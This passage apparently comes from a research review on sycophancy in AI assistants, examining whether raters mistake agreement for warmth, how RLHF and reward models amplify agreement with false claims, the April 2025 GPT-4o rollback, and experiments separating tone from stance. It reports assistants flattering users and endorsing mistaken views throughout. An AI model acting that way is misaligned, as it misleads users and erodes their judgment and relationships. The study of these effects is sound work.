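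These results depend on the language model that graded the answers, and other models often disagreed with it about individual pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two more models grade the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs. When asked which answer was more agreeable, or whether they were equal, any two graders gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time. After allowing for chance, their agreement was between 0.29 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average gaps were still positive in all three datasets, whichever model graded them. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the gaps, so the true ones could be larger. But a bias shared by all three graders could make the measured gaps either too large or too small.

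### How both studies can be right

HH-RLHF is the only dataset that both studies used, and their results on it are close. The more agreeable answer won 59% of pairs without ties before any adjustment, compared with at most 56% in the regression, which adjusted for the other qualities. We would expect such a drop if agreeing answers also tend to be friendlier or better written. The studies measured agreement differently, so the exact difference means little.

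Raters could have a general taste for agreement even though the split by validity seems to suggest otherwise. Suppose that, in the regression formula, agreement and truthfulness each add 0.24 to an answer's log-odds of winning. If the user is right, the agreeing answer is also the truthful one, and it wins 62% of the time. If the user is wrong, the two effects cancel and the agreeing answer wins half the time. Splitting these data by validity would make raters appear to reward agreement only when the user was right, even though their taste for agreement was the same in both cases. HH-RLHF looks roughly like this, so the lack of a gap on invalid claims doesn't rule out a bias towards agreement, because the raters' liking for truth could offset it.

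Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. If the model is worse than the raters at recognising false claims, it will learn to agree in general more than it learns to agree only with valid claims.

Community Alignment is an exception to the pattern, and its use of several languages does not seem to be the reason. In the part of the dataset assigned to English, the gap was even smaller, at 0.7 points. The gap also varied widely with the type of claim the user made. Among annotators in the United States, preferred answers were 10.1 points more agreeable when the user made an invalid factual claim, but 14.2 points less agreeable when the user made a contested claim about themselves.

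Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three ways of collecting choices put raters in different roles. Chatbot Arena voters have normally asked the question themselves, so they believe any sincere claim it contains. HH-RLHF crowdworkers may have been acting. If people enjoy having their own views confirmed, Chatbot Arena voters should reward agreement with invalid claims more than HH-RLHF crowdworkers do. For moral claims they did, by 23.4 points compared with 3.4. But when Chatbot Arena voters had made an invalid claim and invited criticism, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

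However, the datasets differ in topics and models as well as raters. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was also stronger when the user sounded defensive. For contested claims, the gap was 19.5 points when the user seemed closed to feedback and 11.7 when the signals were mixed. The workers may have been playing defensive users and judging the answers in character, or they may have held the views they typed.

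### Sympathy and acceptance in advice

The two studies discussed so far measured agreement. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined social sycophancy, which means excessively protecting the image users want to have of themselves. Its measures include whether an answer validates the user's emotions and whether it accepts the user's framing of a problem. For example, a user might ask, "How do I get my sister to stop being so selfish?" An answer can validate the user's frustration by sympathising with it, and either accept or question the idea that the sister is selfish.

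They found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 in UltraFeedback. The preferred answers offered significantly more emotional validation and used more indirect language. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how far they accepted the user's framing or in how indirect their recommended actions were. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who cite the version published in 2026, count four datasets and describe the differences as small.

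This is the best support in the preference data for the idea that raters want warmth rather than agreement. The winning answers differed significantly in sympathy and soft wording, which are mostly matters of manner, but not in accepting the user's framing, which is much closer to agreement. The lack of a significant difference in framing could have another explanation, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used later versions of the same measures and found that models accepted the user's framing at high rates at nearly every stage of training. If both answers to most requests accept the framing, raters seldom get the chance to choose one that doesn't. The comparison of winning and losing answers also used a two-sample test, which ignores the pairing and can miss differences that a paired test would detect. Emotional validation is also ambiguous, because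 "you're right to be angry" expresses both sympathy and agreement.

### Agreement as a direction inside a model

Yang and colleagues also measured agreement in preference data without having a model read and label the answers. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small language models with public training recipes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a concept sometimes corresponds to a particular direction in the space those numbers define. To find a direction for sycophancy, they gave each model 450 prompts in which a person described their background and opinions, then asked a question with two possible answers, A and B. They recorded the model's internal state at the letter that agreed with the person and at the letter that disagreed, and averaged the difference across prompts. Neither letter is warmer than the other, so tone could not have affected this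 step.

To check that the direction influenced what the models wrote, they then added it to each model's internal state. This made answers clearly more sycophantic in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but had little effect on sycophancy in OLMo 3. Finally, they ran each model on its own preference data and measured how far the answers pointed in this direction. For all three models, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

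This looks like evidence that agreement is rewarded even with tone removed, but warmth may have affected the last step. Across all the training data, the highest-scoring datasets tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. So the direction, though derived from single letters, seems to respond to a pleasant manner too. The chosen answers may have scored higher because they agreed more or because they sounded happier.

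In the same study, most of the models' sycophancy came from the stages before preference training, when they learned from ordinary text and example answers. Yang and colleagues made nine comparisons of models before and after preference training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. In each comparison, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, stronger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so human choices may have had an influence that these tests can't trace. The results also come from models with no more than eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

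### The missing ratings of warmth

No one asked the raters in these four analyses how kind they found the answers. Sharma and colleagues relied on GPT-4's judgments of friendliness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not adjust for tone, so a preference for friendly wording could explain some of the gaps they found.

Ratings of perceived warmth would help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose every rater in HH-RLHF had also scored both answers for kindness. If raters choose agreeing answers because those answers seem kinder to them, the effect of agreement should remain after researchers adjust for friendly wording but largely disappear after they adjust for the kindness scores. If raters simply enjoy agreement, or believe the claim the answer agrees with, some of the effect should remain after either adjustment.

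Even if raters also scored each answer for kindness, the findings would be uncertain, because a rater who prefers an answer for some other reason may then call it kind. The kindness score would then come from the preference, and adjusting for it would make raters seem to confuse agreement with kindness more often than they do. Collecting the scores before raters choose would help a little, but people can form a preference while they read.

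## What preference models and automated judges reward

A small preference for agreement in the labels can have a large effect on an assistant trained on them. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, agreement raised an answer's chance of being preferred to about 56% at most, but an assistant trained on such labels can end up agreeing with users far more often than that.

### How a small preference grows

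Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a preference model makes an assistant more sycophantic. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. In the ideal case, training turns it into

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the preference model's score, β sets how strongly training favors high scores, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An answer's probability therefore grows exponentially with its score.

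Suppose the starting model agrees with the lottery player in 30% of its answers, and agreeing answers all score 0.24 points higher than disagreeing ones, which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. With the same rater preference in each case, the model agrees 35% of the time after training with β = 1, 59% with β = 5, and 83% with β = 10.

Real scores vary for many other reasons, so Shapira and colleagues state the condition more generally. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

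change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. In words, training increases agreement with a false claim exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the others. When β is small, this comes down to whether agreeing answers have the higher average score.

The average score can be misleading under stronger optimisation. Suppose every disagreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, and weak training (β = 0.1) lowers their share slightly, from 30% to 29%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 71%, because it makes the few answers that score 5 much more common. A handful of unusually charming or persuasive false answers could have this effect. The result also depends on the starting model, because if it almost always corrects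 the player, training has few agreeing answers to promote.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the labels. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one, and average over all such pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when B is positive. They can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 56% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but 5% of the time in the tenth, it wins 51% overall, yet B is about −0.08.

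B contains no information about the raters' reasons, so the same B would be amplified in the same way whether raters mistook agreement for kindness, enjoyed being agreed with or made an honest error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this.

Researchers have tested whether public reward models favour agreement. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average in roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher in most. The instructions specified each answer's position but not its tone, so some agreeing answers may have scored higher because they sounded friendlier.

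They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The earlier scores were for a different model's answers, so this was a real prediction, though not a surprising one. The model also became more sycophantic across the prompts as a whole after reinforcement learning. This can happen even though correction scored higher on most prompts, if the score gaps were much larger on the prompts where agreement scored higher.

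Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. In the first lottery example, a penalty of 0.24 would return the rate of agreement to 30%. The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement, and they warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. A detector that mistook sympathy for endorsement would make the assistant colder. They proved that the penalty is the smallest change that prevents amplification, but did not train a model with it.

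### Mixed results with Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues ran an earlier test in 2023 with the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained that model on human judgments of helpfulness, including HH-RLHF, and on AI judgments of harmlessness. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising an argument more when the user says they like it. Answer sycophancy means changing the answer to a factual question to fit the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, in this case attributing a famous poem to the wrong poet.

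To test best-of-N sampling, researchers drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model.

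Shapira and colleagues' condition suggests this could happen because the covariance depends on the prompts and the starting model's answers, and the two procedures differed in both. Sharma and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and left the interaction between preference model and optimisation method for later work. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the preference model can't account for all of its sycophancy.

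Sharma and colleagues found the clearest evidence against the preference model by inserting an exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. When the preference model scored the same candidate answers with this exchange included, the ones it picked were consistently less sycophantic. Its ordinary scores had reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but by less than they could have.

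### Changing one feature of an answer

These tests compare whole answers, which can differ in many ways. Another approach is to rewrite an answer to change only one feature, then see which version a preference model favours. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For sycophancy, they generated 100 opinionated questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to make it more agreeable, then rewrote the result to remove the agreeable language. Comparing the two rewrites helps cancel out other changes that rewriting introduces.

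Four reward models scored both versions. Three general language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the better one, and three people judged each pair. People chose the more agreeable version about half of the time, and the reward models favoured it slightly less often. The language-model judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, so on these figures only these judges exaggerated the human tendency. Sycophancy is an exception to Bharadwaj and colleagues' broader finding that reward models rely too much on superficial features, which is an average over five features.

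The human figure is unreliable, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how well the three raters agreed with one another, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. The average for sycophancy was 74.1%, while three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The raters may have had no shared preference between the versions, or may not have read them closely. This also makes it hard to interpret the paper's finding that the reward models differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, since a model can't reliably match a majority that is mostly noise. The judges' lean towards the agreeable version is too strong to dismiss in this way, because with 85 usable pairs the margin of error on the difference from people is only about 14 points.

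It is less clear what the judges were responding to. The instruction for the agreeable version suggested "validating their perspective and mirroring their language", which could change the answer's position, its tone or both. In the paper's example, a user asks about the health benefits of exercise, and the sycophantic answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful. The user makes no claim to agree with, so the added words are praise. A judge that favored only a warm tone would also choose this answer.

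The human raters were also third parties, paid to judge replies to opinions that the researchers had generated. Their figure of about 50% is weak evidence of how someone who really thinks modern art is lazy would choose.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to testing agreement alone. The user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is", followed by a suggestion. The two competing replies both begin "The answer is" and differ only in the answer they give, so neither is warmer. For questions on which a reward model had favoured the correct answer, the study measured how often a wrong suggestion from the user reversed that preference. The rates ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the reward model and the set of questions. Of two Skywork-Qwen models, the larger had a lower reversal rate on all four sets.

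Tone can't explain these reversals. A reward model may have learned to treat the user's guess as evidence about the answer, which would be reasonable if users are often right, or it may have learned that agreement is rewarded. The study has no human choices on the same pairs, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate a human tendency. Removing the direction inside the model that represented agreement usually reduced how often models gave way, but for one reward model on arithmetic questions, the rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

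A preference model can also learn to treat a stock phrase as a sign of quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added "Yes, you are right." to a proportion of the answers in a training set, such as 40%. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these data was generally the least accurate of those compared on natural examples, especially when the phrase was common. Because the researchers planted the phrase, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often ordinary labels cause it.

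### When the grading criteria ask for agreement

An automated judge can favour sycophancy even when its written instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to reproduce Gemma's choices by scoring answers on a set of named qualities, and sycophancy received a positive weight. Because the qualities were named, the researchers could find the problem and penalise sycophancy directly. Stronger penalties made models' evaluations of a text depend less on whether the user had said they liked it, but did not remove the effect.

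Instructions, such as the supportiveness rubric quoted earlier, can also reward agreement without mentioning sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effects of training with such rubrics, using Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, and 20 values such as supportiveness, empathy and courtesy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and a suppressed rubric that prioritised its opposite. During training, Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them from 1 to 5 under the rubric, and the training algorithm increased the probability of answers that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama with each of the 40 rubrics, plus one with a value-neutral judge for comparison.

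After 1,000 steps, they tested every copy on the same 3,328 messages containing claims that called for some challenge or qualification. Copies trained on the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the suppressed rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew with training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, as we would expect if optimisation amplifies a small difference in reward.

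The copy trained with the neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from the emphasised rubrics raising agreement, and the rest from the suppressed rubrics lowering it. Both shifts are small compared with the neutral judge's rate.

The courtesy rubric makes agreement part of kindness even more explicitly than the supportiveness rubric does. It describes a great answer as one that is "warm, respectful, and never contradicts or embarrasses the user", so a judge that follows it has to count any contradiction as discourtesy. A person who mistakes agreement for warmth does the same without noticing.

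The comparison doesn't isolate that substitution, because the paired rubrics also differ in tone. The rubric that suppresses courtesy rewards "blunt honesty" and corrections without softening language, so an assistant trained on it learns both to be curt and to disagree. A cleaner test would compare two rubrics that both reward warm wording but differ in whether they penalise contradiction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also chose the values because they were likely to produce this result. They started with 3,602 value labels, most of which other researchers had observed in real conversations with AI. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the risk that a judge who overemphasised each value would encourage sycophancy. The researchers kept 200 common, high-risk values and tested them on 20 pairs of answers, asking which answer a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer. They took the final 20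 from the 50 values that most often led to the sycophantic choice. The test question also explained how the value was supposed to cause sycophancy, which may have encouraged the expected response. One selected value was "user compliance", whose rubric rewards answers that never push back.

When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values, some, such as "self-expression", increased inappropriate agreement, while others, such as "realistic expectations", reduced it. The results for the selected values therefore show that a rubric for a pleasant quality can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often ordinary rubrics do. The experiment used one small model and one training method, and the researchers don't treat the 2.95 points as an estimate for deployed assistants.

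### The GPT-4o rollback

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in which user approval may have made a widely used assistant more sycophantic. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the model's behaviour had led OpenAI to change the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o.

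OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could reverse the direction of training. Suppose that agreeing with a false claim lowers an answer's score by 0.3 points on the primary signal and raises it by 0.5 on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, agreement lowers the combined score by 0.14 points. With equal weights, agreement raises it by 0.10, so training favours agreement even though neither signal has changed.

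The checks before release depended partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

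In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that focusing too much on short-term feedback had led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. This resembles the problem with the supportiveness rubric, except that here the standard was unwritten and came partly from users' ratings. OpenAI published no data that could show whether users who pressed thumbs-up were rewarding warmth, agreement or both.

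## Experiments that vary an assistant's manner and its agreement separately

An experimenter, unlike a company that collects thumbs-up ratings, can decide which answers are friendly and which ones agree with the user. In a factorial design, researchers vary two or more features independently, so that every combination occurs and they can estimate each feature's effect separately. In the lottery example, they would show the player one of the four answers in the table, chosen at random, and ask him how kind it seemed.

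### One assistant, allies and opponents

For *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK chat with GPT-5 for up to five minutes about one of five debate motions, such as that the rich should pay more tax. Each participant first responded to four statements about the motion, which placed their view on a five-point scale with neutral in the middle. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the motion and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. After the chat, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 on several scales, including a warmth scale that covered how kind, friendly, warm and sociable it was.

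These participants had their own views on the motion, so the same assistant agreed with some of them and disagreed with others. The link between agreement and perceived warmth therefore can't be explained by one side's case sounding kinder. If the case for higher taxes sounded kinder than the case against, it would sound kinder to supporters and opponents alike. Participants also rated the two sides about equally warm, with averages of 3.20 for assistants that argued for the motion and 3.27 for those that argued against it.

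Participants found an assistant warmer when it shared their opinion. Eder and colleagues report this as r = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.33). This figure is almost certainly a regression slope rather than a correlation, because their figures for competence, trust, satisfaction and persuasiveness, which they also call r, match the slopes in their regression table. A slope of 0.26 means that a participant whose opinion was one point closer to the assistant's side rated it about a quarter of a point warmer. If an assistant favours higher taxes, we would expect someone who mildly supports them to rate it about half a point warmer than someone who mildly opposes them.

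Agreement affected other judgments by similar amounts. For each point closer a rater's opinion was to the assistant's side, trust was 0.29 points higher when the assistant argued for the motion and 0.24 points higher when it argued against it. Competence ratings were 0.23 and 0.20 points higher, respectively. On a standard scale that allows comparison with correlations, the effects on trust and competence were 0.22 and 0.19, less than half the correlation of 0.47 between similarity and attraction among people.

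Because all the ratings rose together, the result doesn't point to a specific confusion between agreement and kindness. Participants may form a better overall impression of an assistant that agrees and then rate it higher on every scale. That is still conflation if the wording was no warmer, but a clearer definition of warmth might do less to correct this broader mistake than it would to correct a misunderstanding of the word "kind".

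Participants thought that assistants on their own side were more persuasive, but assistants on the other side changed their opinions more. In the published regression, a mild opponent of the motion moved about 0.38 points towards an assistant that argued for it, while a mild supporter hardly moved. Part of this difference could be regression to the mean, since people who give a fairly strong opinion tend to give a milder one when asked again. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a chat, so the true difference in persuasion may be smaller, but participants' sense of which assistant had persuaded them was still a poor guide.

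Manner also affected the warmth ratings, which averaged 3.42 for the extroverted assistant and 3.03 for the introverted one. But extroversion is not the same as kindness, since an extrovert can be brash. A quarter of the warmth score came from the word "sociable", which is nearly a synonym for "extroverted". The instructions to be extroverted also made the model describe itself as more agreeable on a personality questionnaire, so they changed more than how outgoing it was. The 0.39-point difference shows that raters respond to manner, but it doesn't measure how much they would reward kind wording.

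Matching personalities did not have the same effect as matching opinions. Introverted participants rated the introverted assistant as less warm than extroverted participants did, and the two groups rated the extroverted assistant as equally warm. If people generally liked anyone similar to themselves, introverts would have rated the introverted assistant as warmer than extroverts did. The effect of a shared opinion therefore seems to come from the opinion itself rather than from similarity in general.

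### Did the opposing assistant sound colder?

GPT-5 wrote each reply in response to what the participant had just typed, so the wording was not fixed, and the assistant may have sounded friendlier when it agreed. In one sample conversation, an agreeing assistant opens its replies with "Exactly!", "Right!" and "I'm with you!", while in another, an opposing assistant opens with phrases like "I see your point, but". Participants who rated the opposing assistant as colder could have been accurately describing its tone. The two samples exaggerate the problem, though, because the agreeing assistant was also extroverted and the opposing one introverted.

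Eder and colleagues tested whether the model followed its instructions by simulating 50 conversations and having GPT-5 classify them. GPT-5 correctly identified the assistant's opinion in all 50 and its personality in 47. This manipulation check shows that the instructions worked, but not that they changed nothing else. Testing that would require comparing the friendliness of the wording in agreeing and opposing conversations.

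There is some reason to doubt that colder wording explains the whole effect. The personality instructions changed the model's style drastically. On the questionnaire's five-point extroversion scale, it scored 5.00 when told to be an extrovert and 1.27 when told to be an introvert. Yet this changed warmth ratings by only 0.39 points, less than the gap of about half a point between mild supporters and mild opponents. If wording were the only cause, the unintended difference in style between agreeing and opposing conversations would have to affect raters more than the deliberate one did. That is possible, because a few words of affirmation may make an assistant seem kinder than exuberance does, but the difference would have to be consistent across hundreds of conversations.

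The participants' own behaviour could also have contributed, because someone who faces constant objections may write more curtly and receive curter replies. The design of Ren and Schaumberg's video calls ruled this out.

### Agreement with and without praise

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied friendliness more directly. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with an assistant based on GPT-4o. They chose the topic because opinion was evenly divided in a pretest, with 45% of people positive, 40% negative and 15% neutral. Every assistant began with a balanced overview and asked what the participant thought. An "adaptive" assistant then emphasised whatever supported the participant's view, while a "consistent" one kept giving pros and cons. Separately, they made the assistant either complimentary, with a warm tone and frequent praise, or neutral,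 with a professional tone and no praise.

Their most striking result concerns authenticity, which they measured by asking whether the assistant seemed artificial or insincere, or seemed to be pretending in order to please. Scores range from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean it seemed more authentic.

| | Balanced throughout | Adapted to the participant's view |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
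| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When the assistant was complimentary, adapting to the participant's view lowered its authenticity rating by 0.48 points. When it was neutral, adapting raised the rating by 0.38. This difference of 0.86 points is an interaction, meaning that the effect of adapting depended on the assistant's manner. A study that varied only agreement, with an even mix of complimentary and neutral assistants, would have found almost no effect because the two effects would have nearly cancelled out.

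The participants' comments suggest why. One man who talked to an adaptive, neutral assistant thought it agreed because he was "making good points". Among those who talked to an adaptive, complimentary assistant, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". Praise and agreement together seem to have made people suspect a motive that neither suggested alone. So raters do not always take agreement for kindness, and a friendly tone can make them less likely to do so.

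But authenticity is only part of warmth. Sincerity was one of four traits that guided the annotators in *Artificial Impressions*, and people can find a flatterer friendly without finding him sincere. In the same experiment, participants felt a stronger sense of human contact with complimentary assistants than with neutral ones (4.10 compared with 3.56). They also had fewer irritated or fault-finding reactions to assistants that adapted to their views than to balanced ones (2.09 compared with 2.75). The assistant's manner made no significant difference to these reactions. This fits the explanation that people find agreement pleasant in itself, or at least find its absence annoying.

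The effect on trust is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much stance and manner changed trust by changing how authentic the assistant seemed. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire after the chat, so someone who already distrusted the assistant may have rated it as less authentic for that reason.

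### Problems with Sun and Wang's comparison

The instructions for a complimentary manner included a list of phrases to use, and one of them, "You're absolutely right!", expresses both praise and agreement. This undermines the comparison because a complimentary assistant that was supposed to stay balanced could still tell participants they were right. In one sample conversation, the participant preferred human drivers, and the balanced assistant replied that they were "absolutely right" about the value of human judgment. The adaptive assistants did not always keep to their assigned stance either. In another sample, one that should have sided with a sceptic spent part of its first reply on the safety record of self-driving cars. A participant assigned to an adaptive, complimentary assistant wrote that its answers "pleasantly countered my statements".

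Participants' ratings differed in the intended directions, but only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored adaptive assistants 4.58 for adapting to their views and consistent ones 4.01. For manner, they rated how encouraging, affirmative, warm, friendly, complimentary and polite the assistant was. Complimentary assistants averaged 4.97 and neutral ones 4.81, compared with 5.22 and 4.52 in a pretest of the same instructions. Sun and Wang report the 0.16-point difference as significant (F = 6.39), but the standard errors they give imply an F of about 1. With those standard errors, an F of 6.39 would require a difference of about 0.39 points, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Even 0.39 points would be a small difference, given that one assistant was told to praise constantly and the other never to praise.

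Participants in all four groups filled in that questionnaire on manner, which is close to a measure of perceived warmth. Their ratings could have shown directly whether assistants seemed warmer when they agreed, but Sun and Wang compare the ratings only between complimentary and neutral assistants.

None of the assistants consistently disagreed, either. A balanced assistant gives reasons on both sides, so it partly agrees with nearly everyone. For a participant with mixed feelings about self-driving cars, the balanced and adaptive assistants should have given similar answers. If people judge assistants as they judged Ren and Schaumberg's listeners, comparing agreement with balance measures only part of the difference between agreement and disagreement. An assistant that politely told every participant they were mistaken might have scored much lower than either of Sun and Wang's, or participants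 might have valued its honesty.

The experiment was also small for the interaction it found. Its partial eta squared was 0.02, which means that the interaction accounted for about 2% of the variation in authenticity left over after the other factors in the analysis. To work out the sample that a repeat would need, researchers convert this to another measure of effect size, f:

f = √(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.14

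A two-by-two experiment needs about 7.85 / f² participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size f at the usual 5% significance level. For the interaction Sun and Wang observed, that is roughly 385 people. They had planned for a larger effect, f = 0.25, which needs only 128. With 224 participants, an effect of the size they observed would reach significance only about 57% of the time.

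The result could still be true, but the size of the effect is hard to trust. A study with little chance of detecting an effect tends to find it when luck has inflated the estimate, so the true interaction may be smaller and a repeat may need more than 385 people. The evidence is weaker for the separate effects than for the claim that praise changes the effect of agreement. Judging by the published standard errors, neither the 0.48-point drop nor the 0.38-point rise would be significant by itself.

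### Where more validation stops seeming warmer

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, followed by replies from an AI assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies at five levels of validation. Participants rated each reply for sycophancy, trust, competence and warmth. The warmth scale covered whether the assistant was warm, friendly and sincere.

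| Level | Tone | Position on the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective and challenging | Questions or criticises it |
| Neutral | Restrained and impersonal | Takes no clear side |
| Affirmative | Polite and mildly warm | Supports it within limits |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving, with praise | Sides with it and reinforces it |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive and flattering | Endorses it fully and glorifies it |

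Participants rated critical replies the least warm and affirmative replies the warmest. Beyond the affirmative level, warmth ratings fell in most conditions, even though the replies became more agreeable and more complimentary. Ratings of trust and competence followed a similar pattern. Participants could tell the levels apart, and their ratings of sycophancy rose most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic levels, where warmth began to fall.

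If raters treated every increase in agreement as an increase in kindness, warmth ratings should have kept rising, so Yu and Rau's result counts against this simplest version of conflation. It is also consistent with Sun and Wang's finding that people grow suspicious when praise and agreement come together. That suspicion may have affected the warmth ratings through the word "sincere", because a reader can find effusive praise friendly but fake.

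We can't tell from this study whether critical replies seemed cold because of their tone or their disagreement, since the two change together at every step, as the table shows. Critical replies challenge the user's view in a challenging tone, and no level combines disagreement with warm wording. Readers found critical replies colder than impersonal ones, which had no friendliness at all. Kindly worded criticism might or might not have closed that gap.

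The one exception to the fall in warmth was relationship conflicts in private life, where the most effusive replies seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones. Yu and Rau suggest that people may read strong validation as emotional support when someone has hurt them. This is plausible, but the replies differed in too many ways to test it. The participants also read about other people's conflicts but answered questions about whether the assistant sided "with me". They therefore had to imagine holding the user's view, which places them somewhere between raters who hold the view and third-party raters. People in a real argument of their own might tolerate or want more flattery than these participants did.

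### Advice about a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to study how an assistant's agreement affects the person who receives it. Even one interaction with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In two studies reported in the paper's 2025 preprint, people who used the sycophantic assistant still rated its responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again than people who used a non-sycophantic one.

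This is strong evidence that raters can reward advice that harms their relationships, but weaker evidence about why they do. In the preprint's exploratory analysis, the sycophantic assistant was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. So the two assistants differed in what they talked about as well as whose side they took. Participants could have preferred a reply that dwelt entirely on their own situation because it felt more attentive.

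An answer's tone can change along with its verdict. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an example that researchers took from Reddit, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Anyone who preferred GPT-4o's answer could have liked the praise, the verdict or both. An answer that praised the intention but still told the person to take the rubbish home would help separate the two effects.

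In the experiments, the sycophantic assistant's higher ratings show the effect of agreement alone only to the extent that it and the non-sycophantic assistant were equally friendly. Trust, quality and willingness to return are also different from perceived warmth. Participants could have trusted the sycophantic assistant more because they thought it had judged the conflict correctly. This honest-error explanation doesn't require them to have mistaken agreement for kindness.

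### Leaks between tone and position

Sun and Wang's stock phrase is an obvious example of a more general problem. An instruction to change an assistant's tone can also change its position, and vice versa. Tone and position then vary together, which a factorial design is supposed to prevent.

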